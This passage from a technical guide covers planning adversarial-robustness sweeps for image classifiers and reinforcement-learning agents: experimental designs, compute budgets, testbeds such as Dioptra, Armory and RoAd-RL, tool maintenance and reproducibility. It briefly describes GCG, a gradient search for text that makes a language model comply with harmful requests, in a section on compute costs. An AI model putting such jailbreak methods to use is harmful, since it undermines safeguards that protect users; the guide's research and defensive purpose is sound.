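The same problem affects methods that stop weak runs early. Successive halving, a common one, trains every configuration briefly and repeatedly keeps only the best. A researcher could train 27 configurations for 2 epochs, then continue the best 9 to epoch 6, the best 3 to epoch 18 and the best one to epoch 54. This takes 162 epochs, while training all 27 to epoch 54 would take 1,458. But it favours configurations that learn quickly, and in the fine-tuning study a rule that dropped the lower half after five epochs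 might have discarded the top three.

That evidence is only suggestive, because the five-epoch runs had their own tuned settings and were not the first five epochs of the longer runs. The choice of score also matters, since the eventual winner came 57th in the points ranking but sixth by average accuracy. Early stopping is safer for tuning the learning rate within a cell, as the study used it, than for dropping whole cells, because a dropped cell leaves a gap in the grid.

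### Fractional designs and covering arrays

A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the grid, so that each factor's average effect can still be estimated. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Take three factors with two levels each: augmentation, weight averaging and loss. The full grid has eight cells, and this fraction runs four:

| Augmentation | Weight averaging | Loss | Robust accuracy |
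|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | Off | TRADES | 53.66% |
| CutMix | Off | Adversarial training | 52.53% |
| Pad-and-crop | On | Adversarial training | 54.44% |
| CutMix | On | TRADES | 57.50% |

The accuracies come from Rebuffi and colleagues' test of CutMix and averaging, and the loss column is invented. Even if the loss makes no difference, the two TRADES runs average 55.6% and the other two 53.5%, so TRADES appears to add 2.1 points. The gap arises because CutMix works best with weight averaging, and the four runs can't separate that interaction from the effect of the loss.

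Most sweeps are run to find interactions, so a small fraction of the full grid is a poor choice for the main factors. It is more useful for a first check of many settings that probably matter little, such as batch size or warm-up length. Any setting that appears to have an effect can then go into a full grid.

A covering array instead includes every pair of levels from different factors at least once. Without the seeds, the worked grid has 1,080 cells. A covering array needs at least 20, because 5 attacks and 4 architectures make 20 pairs, and 20 cells are enough to cover every other pair too. This small set works well for finding software faults before the real sweep. For example, Foolbox's version of the FMN attack crashes under ℓ0 but runs under ℓ∞. A covering array with the norm as a factor would catch this fault, because it depends on two factors, the attack and the norm. One epoch of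 training per model is enough to find such faults.

Covering arrays work badly for measuring robustness. Most pairs of settings appear in only one or two runs, so a difference in their results could come from any of the other factors. These arrays also undermine worst-case scoring. Covering every pair among attacks, defences and budgets takes 15 runs per model instead of 45, but it tests each combination of defence and budget against only one or two of the five attacks, and an input that survives those may fail under the others.

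### What real sweeps have cost

Published compute figures often leave out tuning and failed runs. Three studies from 2025 give both the compute behind their results and an estimate for the whole project. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used about one GPU-year for its final results and six for prototypes and early experiments. The other two are *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, which ran its main experiments with at least three seeds, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, which attacked models for tabular data.

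| Study | GPU-hours for the results | GPU-hours for the whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | About 8,800 | About 61,000 | 7 |
| *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* | 600 | About 2,100 | 3.5 |
| *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* | 459 | About 1,400 | 3 |

The GPU-hours are not directly comparable, because the first study used older V100 GPUs and the others used L40S GPUs. The figures also need checking, because the study of tabular models converts its 459 GPU-hours to 7.65 GPU-days, but 459 hours is about 19 days. A single attack took more than 90% of that study's compute, so speeding up everything else would have saved less than 10%.

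The split of compute between training and testing varies just as much for language models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports about 16 GPU-hours of training per seed for its largest model and 40 minutes of robustness testing. It says hyperparameter searches made total compute much greater, but gives no figure. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarially training a model that scores chatbot answers took about 36 GPU-hours, and the most demanding robustness test took another 24 GPU-hours per model.

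In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), testing one language model with one seed on 200 harmful requests took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour with two of its attacks, but 3 to 10 with GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that makes a model comply. Running GCG with all ten of the study's seeds would take 30 to 100 GPU-hours per model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates about 800 GPU-hours for a whole project.

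Analysis can take longer than training when the models are small. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) trained 60 small networks in 26 minutes, but computing maps of their internal representations took 35 minutes and the statistical tests took 39.

Researchers should therefore plan for more compute than the published grid needs. At the three ratios in the table, the full worked grid would need about 9,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours from first prototype to final result, and the staged version about 2,900 to 6,700. Three studies are too few for a reliable multiplier, but a researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours should probably plan the staged version.

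## How open testbeds are organised, and how to choose one

The worked grid needs 72 training runs and 3,240 attack runs. Someone has to start each one with the right settings, notice if it fails and save its result. A testbed automates most of this work and lets a researcher add an attack or a defence without rewriting the code around it.

### The parts most testbeds share

Most testbeds have five parts. A registry holds the available models, datasets, attacks and defences. An interface defines the inputs and outputs of each type of component. A configuration lists the components and settings for a run. A queue holds runs until a worker is free. The worker is often a Docker container, which bundles a program with the software versions it needs. A results store keeps the output of each run.

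The shared interface saves the most work. Suppose a sweep has 4 types of model, 5 attacks and 3 inference defences. Without a shared interface, each of the 60 combinations may need its own connecting code. With one, the researcher writes 12 components, and adding a sixth attack takes one more component instead of connecting code for up to 12 more combinations.

A testbed's interface can also make some tests difficult. For example, if it gives an attack access to the classifier but not to the purifier in front of it, users have to work around the testbed to run an adaptive attack.

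Three testbeds show how differently developers build these parts. Dioptra comes from NIST, and Armory from DARPA's GARD programme. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a testbed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Part | Dioptra | Armory | RoAd-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Plugins on a server | Built-in baselines and external code repositories | Classes in a Python package |
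| Interface | Typed inputs and outputs for every function | Classes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Four base classes |
| Configuration | A workflow file, plus values for each job | One JSON settings file per run | Command-line options or a Python object |
| Queue and workers | A shared queue with Docker workers | A Docker container for each run | An ordinary Python process |
| Results store | Server storage with version records | Files in an output folder | CSV and JSON files |

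### One job in Dioptra

Dioptra is the most complete system of the three for running experiments. NIST first built it to test image classifiers, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* (2024), but it can run any Python code. Version 1.1.0 was released on 19 February 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages.

#### Plugins and entrypoints

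A job starts with ordinary Python functions, such as one that trains a model and one that attacks it. The researcher adds the line `@pyplugs.register` above each function, uploads the file to a plugin and registers each function's inputs and outputs. In Dioptra, a registered function is called a task. NIST's *Running Hello World* explains that the registered name must match the function's name exactly.

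An entrypoint then joins tasks into a workflow that can run repeatedly with different settings. Its core is the task graph, a short text file that lists the steps and shows which outputs feed which inputs. The example in NIST's *Task Graph* has five steps, in this order:

| Step | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `rng` | Sets the random seed | Nothing |
| `trained_model` | Trains a model | A model, a dataset and a number of epochs |
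| `predictions` | Runs the defended model on test data | `defended_model` |
| `defended_model` | Trains the model further on adversarial data | `trained_model` |
| `metrics` | Computes the scores | `predictions` |

The file lists `predictions` before the step it depends on, which works because Dioptra runs a step only after any steps whose output it uses. The `rng` step produces no output for other steps to use, so the file lists it as an explicit dependency of the three steps that need the seed. Without those lines, Dioptra could start training before setting the seed.

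This example needs two changes before it is used in a sweep. The seed is fixed at 1234, so every job would use the same one. Replacing it with a parameter, `$seed`, lets each job set its own. The defence step also seems to take a ready-made set of adversarial images, whereas standard adversarial training makes new ones as the model changes. It would be better to pass the attack's settings to the training function.

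Before a job runs, Dioptra checks that each value has the type that the next step requires. In an example from NIST's *Entrypoints*, the check catches text being passed to a task that needs a table of data. It can't catch a wrong value of the right type. Budgets of 8 and 8/255 are both numbers, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 lets the attacker replace the whole image. Researchers could catch some of these mistakes by defining their own types, with separate ones for images on the 0–1 and 0–255 scales.

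#### Experiments, queues and workers

An experiment in Dioptra lists the entrypoints its users may run. A job is one run of an entrypoint with particular values. When a user submits a job through the web page or the Python client, the server puts it on a queue. A worker that watches the queue picks up the job, runs its tasks in order and records the results.

Dioptra can run on one laptop or across several machines. NIST's *Architecture Overview* warns that a laptop severely limits computation, which rules out most adversarial training. Dioptra's two default workers also use only CPUs, but NIST supplies GPU versions for PyTorch and TensorFlow as optional downloads. If a job's queue name doesn't exactly match the name in a worker's settings, the job stays "queued" and never runs.

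#### Artefacts, metrics and snapshots

Jobs produce two kinds of result. An artefact is an output saved to disk, such as a trained model or a set of adversarial images. A metric is a number recorded for one step of a job, such as training accuracy at a given epoch. The entrypoint has a second graph that specifies which outputs to save and how, so the training and attack functions don't need storage code.

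Dioptra also keeps snapshots, which are stored versions of plugins, entrypoints, artefacts and other resources. If someone edits an attack in March, the attack jobs from February stay linked to the version they used.

Dioptra's access control is less developed. According to NIST's *Dioptra Components*, all users currently belong to a single public group, so a shared server is a poor choice for tests in which the attackers must not see the defenders' code. Each team could run its own server instead.

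### Turning a set of values into a set of jobs

A sweep in Dioptra is a loop. The job-creation call in NIST's *Experiments Client Methods* submits one job with one set of values, and NIST lists no call that submits a whole grid. For the attack runs in the worked grid, the loop would look roughly like this:

```python
for model in trained_models:        # 72 saved models
    for attack in attacks:          # 5
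        for eps in budgets:         # 3
            for defence in defences:  # 3, including none
                client.experiments.jobs.create(
                    experiment_id=EXPERIMENT,
                    entrypoint_id=ATTACK,
                    entrypoint_snapshot_id=ATTACK_VERSION,
                    queue_id=GPU_QUEUE,
                    values={"attack": attack, "eps": eps,
                            "defence": defence},
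                    artifact_values={"model": {
                        "id": model.id,
                        "snapshotId": model.snapshot_id}},
                )
```

The last argument passes each job a model that an earlier job trained and saved. The sweep therefore uses two entrypoints, one for training (72 jobs) and one for attacks (3,240 jobs). A single entrypoint for both would be simpler to write, but it would retrain a model for each of the 3,240 cells. Landseer avoids this retraining by detecting repeated steps automatically, while a Dioptra user has to split the workflow to avoid it.

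Some of the defaults don't suit a large sweep:

- If the call doesn't specify a snapshot, the job uses the latest version of the entrypoint. Editing the attack halfway through the sweep would then split the grid between two versions.
- Jobs have a time limit. Training that takes 20 hours may need a longer one than the server's default.
- The call that fetches an experiment's metrics returns ten entries at a time by default, so a script that makes a single request would miss nearly all the results.
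- Undefined and infinite values come back as text, such as "nan", and need converting before anyone calculates an average.

The researcher also has to decide how much work to put in each job. With one cell per job, a crash loses at most half an hour of work. But if each job takes two minutes to load its model and data, 3,240 jobs waste 108 GPU-hours, about 3.5% of the grid's total. Grouping the nine combinations of budget and defence for each model and attack gives 360 jobs of about four and a half hours, which waste only 12 GPU-hours, but a crash may then lose several hours of results. Saving each result as soon as it is ready avoids most of that loss. If a few jobs fail for a fixable reason, such as a full disk, the researcher can reset their status and rerun only those jobs.

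### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM started ART, a Python library of attacks and defences, and donated it to the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2020. ART provides components but no queue or results store. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues count 74 attacks and 37 defences in it, far more than in most similar tools (*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, 2026).

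Armory is a testbed built around ART. DARPA credits researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with building the GARD tools. An Armory user writes a JSON file that names a scenario, a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence, then runs it with `armory run` and the file's name. Armory starts a Docker container with the required software, runs the evaluation, saves the results to an output folder and removes the container. For debugging, the user can instead work inside the container or start a notebook there.

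Every attack and defence in Armory is a subclass of an ART class, so it inherits the parent's methods and can replace some of them. All ART attacks produce their altered inputs through the same method, so Armory can run any of them without special code. Switching attacks usually means changing a few lines of the JSON file.

An Armory evaluation that uses ART's implementation of an attack is affected by any faults in that implementation. ART's Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, is one of the weak versions in AttackBench, so a defence might survive it only because ART implements the attack poorly. Users can supply a better implementation, but they first have to wrap it in an ART class.

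Armory's command line is set up for single evaluations. Its documentation lists three commands, which run a settings file, start a container and execute one command inside a container. The simplest way to run a grid is therefore to write a script that creates one JSON settings file per cell and runs the files in turn. The files are a readable record of each cell, but the script also has to spread them over the available GPUs and find the runs that failed.

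#### The move to armory-library

Armory's developers now reserve the original testbed for GARD participants and direct everyone else to armory-library, according to the notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a record of the project's code repository. The newer package contains much of the same evaluation code, which users can import into their own Python programs.

The notice's description of armory-library as "under active development" seems out of date. In October 2025, piwheels' *armory-library* package listing showed no release after version 24.6.1 of 26 June 2024. The original repository last changed on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. These dates fit a programme due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Armory is still worth consulting for its scenarios and baseline settings, but anyone basing a new sweep on either package would probably have to maintain the code themselves.

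### RobustBench and RobustART

RobustBench combines a leaderboard with a collection of the models on it. Its Python package can download a listed model given the model's name, its dataset and the threat model it was trained for. Researchers can test these published models against other attacks, budgets or norms without training anything, as *Auto-ART* did with ten of them.

RobustBench accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions, which make AutoAttack's results more reliable. The model's gradients must generally not be zero, which excludes the rounding defence described earlier. The model must always give the same output for the same input, which excludes diffusion purifiers and other randomised defences. It must not run an optimisation while making a prediction, which excludes most test-time adaptation. If an adaptive attack reduces a model's accuracy below AutoAttack's result, the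 leaderboard can also show that lower accuracy.

RobustBench's rules suit a public ranking but exclude much of what a sweep might test, so the benchmark is most useful to a sweep as a source of models and reference results. It is less useful for comparing architectures or training methods, because the listed models often differ in both.

RobustART, the software behind the 2021 ImageNet study by Tang and colleagues, is closer to a testbed. It has four modules, for models, training, noises and evaluation. The training module applies a chosen recipe to any architecture. The noise module covers deliberate attacks, natural noise such as blur, and system noise, which comes from differences in how software decodes and resizes images. System noise rarely appears in robustness grids, though it can affect any model that moves from lab to product. A user can hold the training recipe fixed while changing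 the architecture, or the reverse, which RobustBench can't do.

### RoAd-RL's sweeps

RoAd-RL (June 2026) shows that a small testbed can run a useful grid. It has four base classes, for policies (the trained agents), attacks, defences and metrics. To add a defence, a user writes a class with one method that takes the agent's observation and returns a modified version.

In RoAd-RL, one command can run several cells of the grid. The user names an environment, a training algorithm, an attack and a defence, then lists the budgets and seeds to try. In an example from Mohan and colleagues, one command runs PGD with four budgets and three seeds against an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft, and RoAd-RL saves the 12 sets of results as CSV and JSON files. Each command takes only one attack and one defence, so a full grid needs a loop around the command or a longer list of settings in Python.

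Mohan and colleagues tested 6 agents with 4 attack settings (including no attack) and 8 defence settings (including no defence), for 192 configurations. They ran each configuration at five budgets, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 115,200 episodes. They scored each configuration by the area under its curve of reward against budget, divided by the same agent's score with no attack, so 1.0 means the agent did as well as it did without an attack.

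The strongest result for a defence came from an agent trained with an algorithm called SAC. PGD cut its score on the landing task to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. On a driving task, PGD did no harm to an undefended SAC agent, which scored 1.00, but averaging lowered the score under attack to 0.53. Mohan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that this defence "consistently achieves strong performance", despite the loss on the driving task. A grid limited to the landing task would have missed that loss.

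RoAd-RL's attack interface may make its defences look more robust than they are. An attack receives the observation, the agent and the budget, but not the defence, which runs afterwards, so it computes its gradients as if the defence weren't there. RoAd-RL's defence scores are therefore best read as results against an attacker unaware of the defence. To run an adaptive attack, a researcher can write a policy class that contains both the defence and the agent, and attack that.

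The other feature is the default step size for PGD, which is the budget divided by the number of steps. With ten steps, the attack reaches the edge of its budget only if every step moves in the same direction. This may be why PGD did less damage than the single-step attack to one of the landing agents, which scored 0.85 under PGD and 0.79 under the single-step attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest instead that one step is enough to push that agent across a sensitive boundary. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because both attacks try to raise the loss at each moment rather than lower the total reward, so the stronger attack need not reduce the agent's score more. Repeating the PGD runs with a larger step size would help to settle the question.

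### The Pentagon's JATIC tools

The Joint AI Test and Evaluation Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a Pentagon programme that develops separate testing tools with a shared interface, a library called MAITE. MAITE defines common types for testing models that learn from labelled data (JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*).

MAITE's interface is looser than Armory's. An Armory attack must subclass an ART class, but a MAITE component only needs the right methods with the right types. Developers can often make an existing tool compatible by adding a small adapter, without changing the rest of its code.

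Two JATIC tools are relevant to a robustness sweep. HEART is a "hardened" extension of ART for test and evaluation, and piwheels' *heart-library* lists version 0.7.0 from 8 July 2025. NRTK realistically simulates the changes that sensors and their surroundings make to images. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains that these changes can work as MAITE augmentations for image classification and object detection. A researcher could use the same evaluation code to test a detector against deliberate attacks and poor imaging conditions.

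MAITE has no queue or results store, so a large sweep needs other software to schedule its runs. MAITE is most useful to organisations that must exchange models and tests with the Pentagon or its suppliers.

The US Energy Department offers a hosted alternative, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* covered in April 2026. Utilities, vendors and researchers in the energy sector can upload models to it and run adversarial tests on them. A hosted platform gives all its users the same tests and saves them from running servers, but they have to hand over their models and may not be able to add an attack designed for their own defence.

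### How long open tools stay maintained

Attack libraries depend on frameworks such as PyTorch that change every few months, so an unmaintained library may eventually stop working. In August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published the first systematic study of how long such tools last. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub with 43 terms and kept 17 of the 334 additional candidates, for a total of 28.

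A tool counted as active if its main code branch had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active: ART, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL, SecML-Torch and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, including CleverHans, Foolbox and TorchAttacks. The owners of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived it.

Of the five active tools, ART is essentially the only option for someone who wants a broad library of attacks on image models. It has 74 attacks, while the other four have 29 between them, and at least two of those four seem, from their names, to be for malware detectors or language models. Evasion attacks, which alter a model's inputs, make up 89.1% of the attack support in the study, so there is little support for poisoning, backdoors and model theft.

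The median time from a tool's first code change to inactivity was 3.39 years, and about 30% of tools were still active after five years. The paper also gives a median of 2.89 years. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter figure probably runs to the last change and the longer one to the end of the waiting period. Both are short compared with the life of a leaderboard or a product that needs regular retesting. They are also rough estimates, because the calculation included only 27 tools.

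#### What "inactive" does not mean

An inactive tool may still work well. Owotogbe and colleagues say the label means only that a tool has not changed recently, not that it is unusable or abandoned. The clearest example is AutoAttack, which last changed in 2023 but remains the standard test for image classifiers. Frequent changes to its attacks would make new results harder to compare with old ones.

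The label also depends on the 180-day limit. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received changes earlier in 2025, so a one-year limit could have raised the number of active tools from 5 to as many as 11.

Active maintenance doesn't guarantee correct attacks or quick help. ART was the most active tool in the study, but several of its attacks did badly in AttackBench. Its closed issues had been open for 173 days on average, compared with 149 for Foolbox, which is inactive.

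The study does not cover Dioptra, Armory, RobustBench or RobustART, and it predates RoAd-RL. By the same rule, Armory would count as inactive and Dioptra almost certainly as active, since NIST published Dioptra packages on 17 January 2026.

Installing the tool with the framework version that the sweep will use, then running one cell of each type, is a better test than the date of the tool's last change. A covering array that pairs every attack with every norm and architecture makes these runs quick.

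### Choosing a testbed

The table compares the tools by what a sweep needs from them. Testbeds for language models differ enough that they are not included.

| Tool | Inputs | What users can swap | Support for sweeps | Records | Latest dated release or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Any, through Python code | Every step of the workflow | One job per cell, from a loop | Jobs, metrics, artefacts and snapshots | 1.1.0, 19 February 2026 |
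| Armory and armory-library | Images, speech and other sensor data | Models, data, attacks and defences | One settings file per cell in the original | Output files | Armory, January 2024; armory-library, June 2024 |
| ART | Images, tables, audio and video | Models, attacks and defences | User's own script | User's own | Changes in the second half of 2025 |
| RobustBench | Images | Models | None; it ranks finished models | Public leaderboard | Leaderboard results from April 2026 |
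| RobustART | ImageNet images | Architectures, training methods and noises | Grids over architecture and training | Published results and models | 2021 study |
| RoAd-RL | Observations of reinforcement-learning agents | Agents, attacks, defences and metrics | Budgets and seeds in one command | CSV and JSON files | June 2026 |
| MAITE with HEART and NRTK | Mostly images | Models, data and image changes | User's own script | User's own | HEART 0.7.0, July 2025 |

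One person running a few dozen image cells on one machine probably doesn't need a full testbed. RobustBench models, AutoAttack, a second attack library and a script that saves every result to a file would be enough. Using Dioptra means running several linked services and registering every function, which is worth the effort only when the grid is large or several people share it.

Dioptra is the best choice in the table for the worked grid. Running 3,312 jobs on eight GPUs requires a queue, and the links between jobs, saved models and code versions are hard to rebuild from a folder of files. Dioptra's version records also help if an outside auditor has to check the results. However, the researcher has to find and register good implementations of the attacks, whereas Armory and RoAd-RL come with some.

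Reinforcement-learning researchers can start with RoAd-RL if they change the PGD step size and attack each defence together with its agent. For other data, researchers mostly have to choose between Dioptra with their own attacks and a script built on ART.

Before running new experiments, the researcher should check that the testbed reproduces a known result. RobustBench lists the best TRADES model from Zhang and colleagues at 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Running the same model and attack in the testbed on all 10,000 test images should give almost exactly that figure. With only 1,000 images, a result two or three points away could be chance. A larger difference usually points to a mistake in the connecting code, such as images on the wrong scale or a model left in training mode, and the same mistake would affect every other cell in the sweep.

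It also helps to keep the attacks, defences and training code as plain Python functions, with only a thin layer connecting them to the testbed. If the testbed later stops working, the researcher will need to replace only that layer. Dioptra makes this easy because it registers ordinary functions.

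## Making a sweep reproducible

Checking a sweep can mean three things. A rerun uses the same code and data and should give the same numbers. A reimplementation uses new code written from the published description and should give the same result within some tolerance. An extension changes the conditions, such as the dataset or the amount of training data, to test whether the conclusion still holds.

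A sound result may not hold in a new setting. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix with weight averaging beat pad-and-crop by three points on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same pipeline but added a million generated images. Under AutoAttack, CutMix then scored 62.81% and flips and crops scored 63.35%. The earlier finding probably still holds for small training sets, but it doesn't hold with this much extra data.

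*Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) treats a study as a set of hypotheses linked to experiments, results and interpretations. By its definition, an independent team reproduces a study when the team's results support the original hypotheses. This suits a sweep, because 72 retrained models can't be expected to match the original results to the second decimal place. But it requires precise hypotheses, such as "TRADES with β = 6 beats standard adversarial training by at least one point under AutoAttack on all three architectures".

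Extensions are also harder to run. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tested two published tools that predict when a neural network will be wrong. They had trouble rerunning the tools on the original data, and more trouble running each tool on the other's data. The tools had hard-coded settings, prepared their data differently, and computed metrics with the same name in different ways.

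### How much results vary between runs

#### Random seeds

A random seed determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the random augmentations. Wang and colleagues trained one WideResNet-28-10 configuration five times and got 63.35% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

Other settings are much less stable. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one at 99.4% clean accuracy. They then measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer. At a budget of 0.007, it averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the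 budget.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness of at most 9.85 points, without confidence intervals. The comparison is weak because their ten networks were trained normally, while the papers were trying to improve certified robustness. Le and Cao also tested only 100 inputs per network and allowed five minutes for each proof, so some of the variation may come from how hard a network is to analyse. The result is still a good reason to train undefended baselines with several seeds, since networks with almost identical clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness.

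Training ten networks and publishing the best one doesn't solve the problem because, as Le and Cao point out, it turns the seed into a tuned setting, and the winner's advantage may be luck. When they split the 100 inputs into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or more on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars photographs. Chance alone would weaken the correlation with only 50 inputs in each half, but this noise is also a reason not to trust a winner chosen on so few inputs.

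Changing the seed can also reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences meant to stop people from retraining an openly released model to do harm. The main results used one seed, and RepNoise did better in two of the attack settings. The researchers then reran those two settings with three seeds. In one of them, RepNoise did better only with the original seed. The harmfulness scores (lower is better) were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for RepNoise and 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 for BECON.

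#### The choice of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from some point in training. The choice of checkpoint to test matters a great deal in adversarial training because of robust overfitting, in which further training lowers accuracy on attacked test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with continued training.

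Uneven use of early stopping had distorted comparisons between methods. The published TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues also stopped standard adversarial training early, using the same architecture and 20-step PGD attack, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

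The checkpoint rule can still decide a ranking. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained the same small network with three optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. These are the robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Optimiser | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.81% | 41.73% |
| Muon | 43.86% | 43.68% |
| AdamW | 39.64% | 38.63% |

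SGD scores two points higher than Muon at the best checkpoint but two points lower at the last checkpoint. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the way they chose the best checkpoint may have introduced bias.

Robust overfitting also varies across a grid. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it severe at large training budgets and much milder at 2/255. Wang and colleagues found a gap of nine points between the best and last checkpoints without generated images, and almost none with 500,000 or more. Adding 500,000 generated images raises robust accuracy by 17.5 points at the last checkpoint (from 45.29% to 62.77%) but by 8.4 points at the best checkpoint, so a sweep that tests only last checkpoints would report about double the benefit.

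The simplest protection is to report both checkpoints for every training method, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* does.

#### Small training settings

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods. The papers used three different values of weight decay, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and between 30 and 300 epochs. Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time on CIFAR-10:

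| Change | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | −5.8 points under AutoAttack, −7.2 under PGD |
| AdamW instead of SGD | −6.1 under AutoAttack |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128, same learning rate | −6.4 under PGD |
| Batches of 512, with the learning rate raised in proportion | −1.1 under PGD |
| Batch normalisation in test mode while building the training attacks | Between −0.3 and +0.2 under AutoAttack |
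| Budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 | Between −0.3 and +0.8 under AutoAttack |

The first and last four rows don't all use the same network, but the effect sizes are clear enough. Several of these settings matter more than the choice between two competing defences, and their effects don't show up in clean accuracy, which stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% for the three values of weight decay.

Weight decay can also reverse the ranking of TRADES and standard adversarial training. With the settings from each method's own code, standard adversarial training scored 52.19% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 51.54%. When both used a weight decay of 0.0005 and all other settings matched, TRADES scored 53.83% and standard adversarial training scored 52.19%. With 0.0002 for both, TRADES scored 50.94% and standard adversarial training scored 48.72%. Copying each method's published settings is therefore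 a poor way to compare methods.

Using one recipe for every cell is risky because the best value of a setting may change with the conditions. For example, Pang and colleagues recommend a batch size of 128, but when Wang and colleagues trained on five million generated images, a batch size of 2,048 worked best and beat 128 by 1.6 points.

#### Input normalisation, libraries and hardware

Many networks expect normalised inputs, with the average subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, an attack that changes the normalised values by up to 8/255 changes the actual pixels by at most 2/255. This is a quarter of the intended budget, so the model looks much more robust than it is. Making normalisation the first layer of the network avoids this, because every attack then changes the pixels directly.

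Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical results. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, so the order of addition can vary between runs, and the rounding error varies with it. Over thousands of training steps, these tiny differences can grow until two runs with the same seed produce different networks. A new library or driver version can have the same effect. Runs with the same seed will then probably differ about as much as runs with different seeds.

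According to Le and Cao, organisers of a 2025 competition for verification tools found that hardware can affect even proofs, because rounding could make the same verification give different results on different machines. The results of attack code vary more, as AttackBench showed for different implementations of the same attack.

### Holding out data and attacks

When a researcher uses a test score to choose a setting, the choice partly reflects chance in that test. Suppose 20 settings produce equally robust models, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.9 points above its true accuracy on average. The bias is smaller in practice, because models tend to fail on the same images, but it grows with the number of settings.

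Holding out some training images for these choices lowers robust accuracy very little. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on them. If the sweep uses generated images, the generator should not train on the held-out images either.

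Attacks need the same separation. For example, a single-step attack used in training can't reveal catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network remained robust to the single-step attack used in training. Choosing a checkpoint with the training attack could therefore have selected a network with almost no robustness to PGD.

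The attack used to choose settings can also give misleading results. Pang and colleagues tested a method that weakens the training attack in the early epochs. It raised clean accuracy by 4 points and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.4 points, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues sensibly chose checkpoints with 40-step PGD on held-out images, then reported AutoAttack results on the test images. A sweep can go further by reserving one more attack, such as a minimum-norm attack, and running it only once all settings are final. If a ranking changes under that attack, the settings may have adapted to the other attacks. The final robust accuracy should still count the reserved attack's successes, so that holding it back doesn't weaken the evaluation. For an inference defence, the researcher should tune the settings against one adaptive attack,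 freeze them, and then design a second adaptive attack.

### A record for each cell

Each cell needs a record that lets someone else identify exactly what ran. The following example is for one attack run. The values are invented, and the hashes (short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes) are cut short:

```yaml
cell: cifar10_wrn-28-10_trades-b6_cutmix_seed2_autoattack
data:
  test_sha256: 9c1e...          # 10,000 test images
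  validation_sha256: 41d7...    # 1,000 images held out of training
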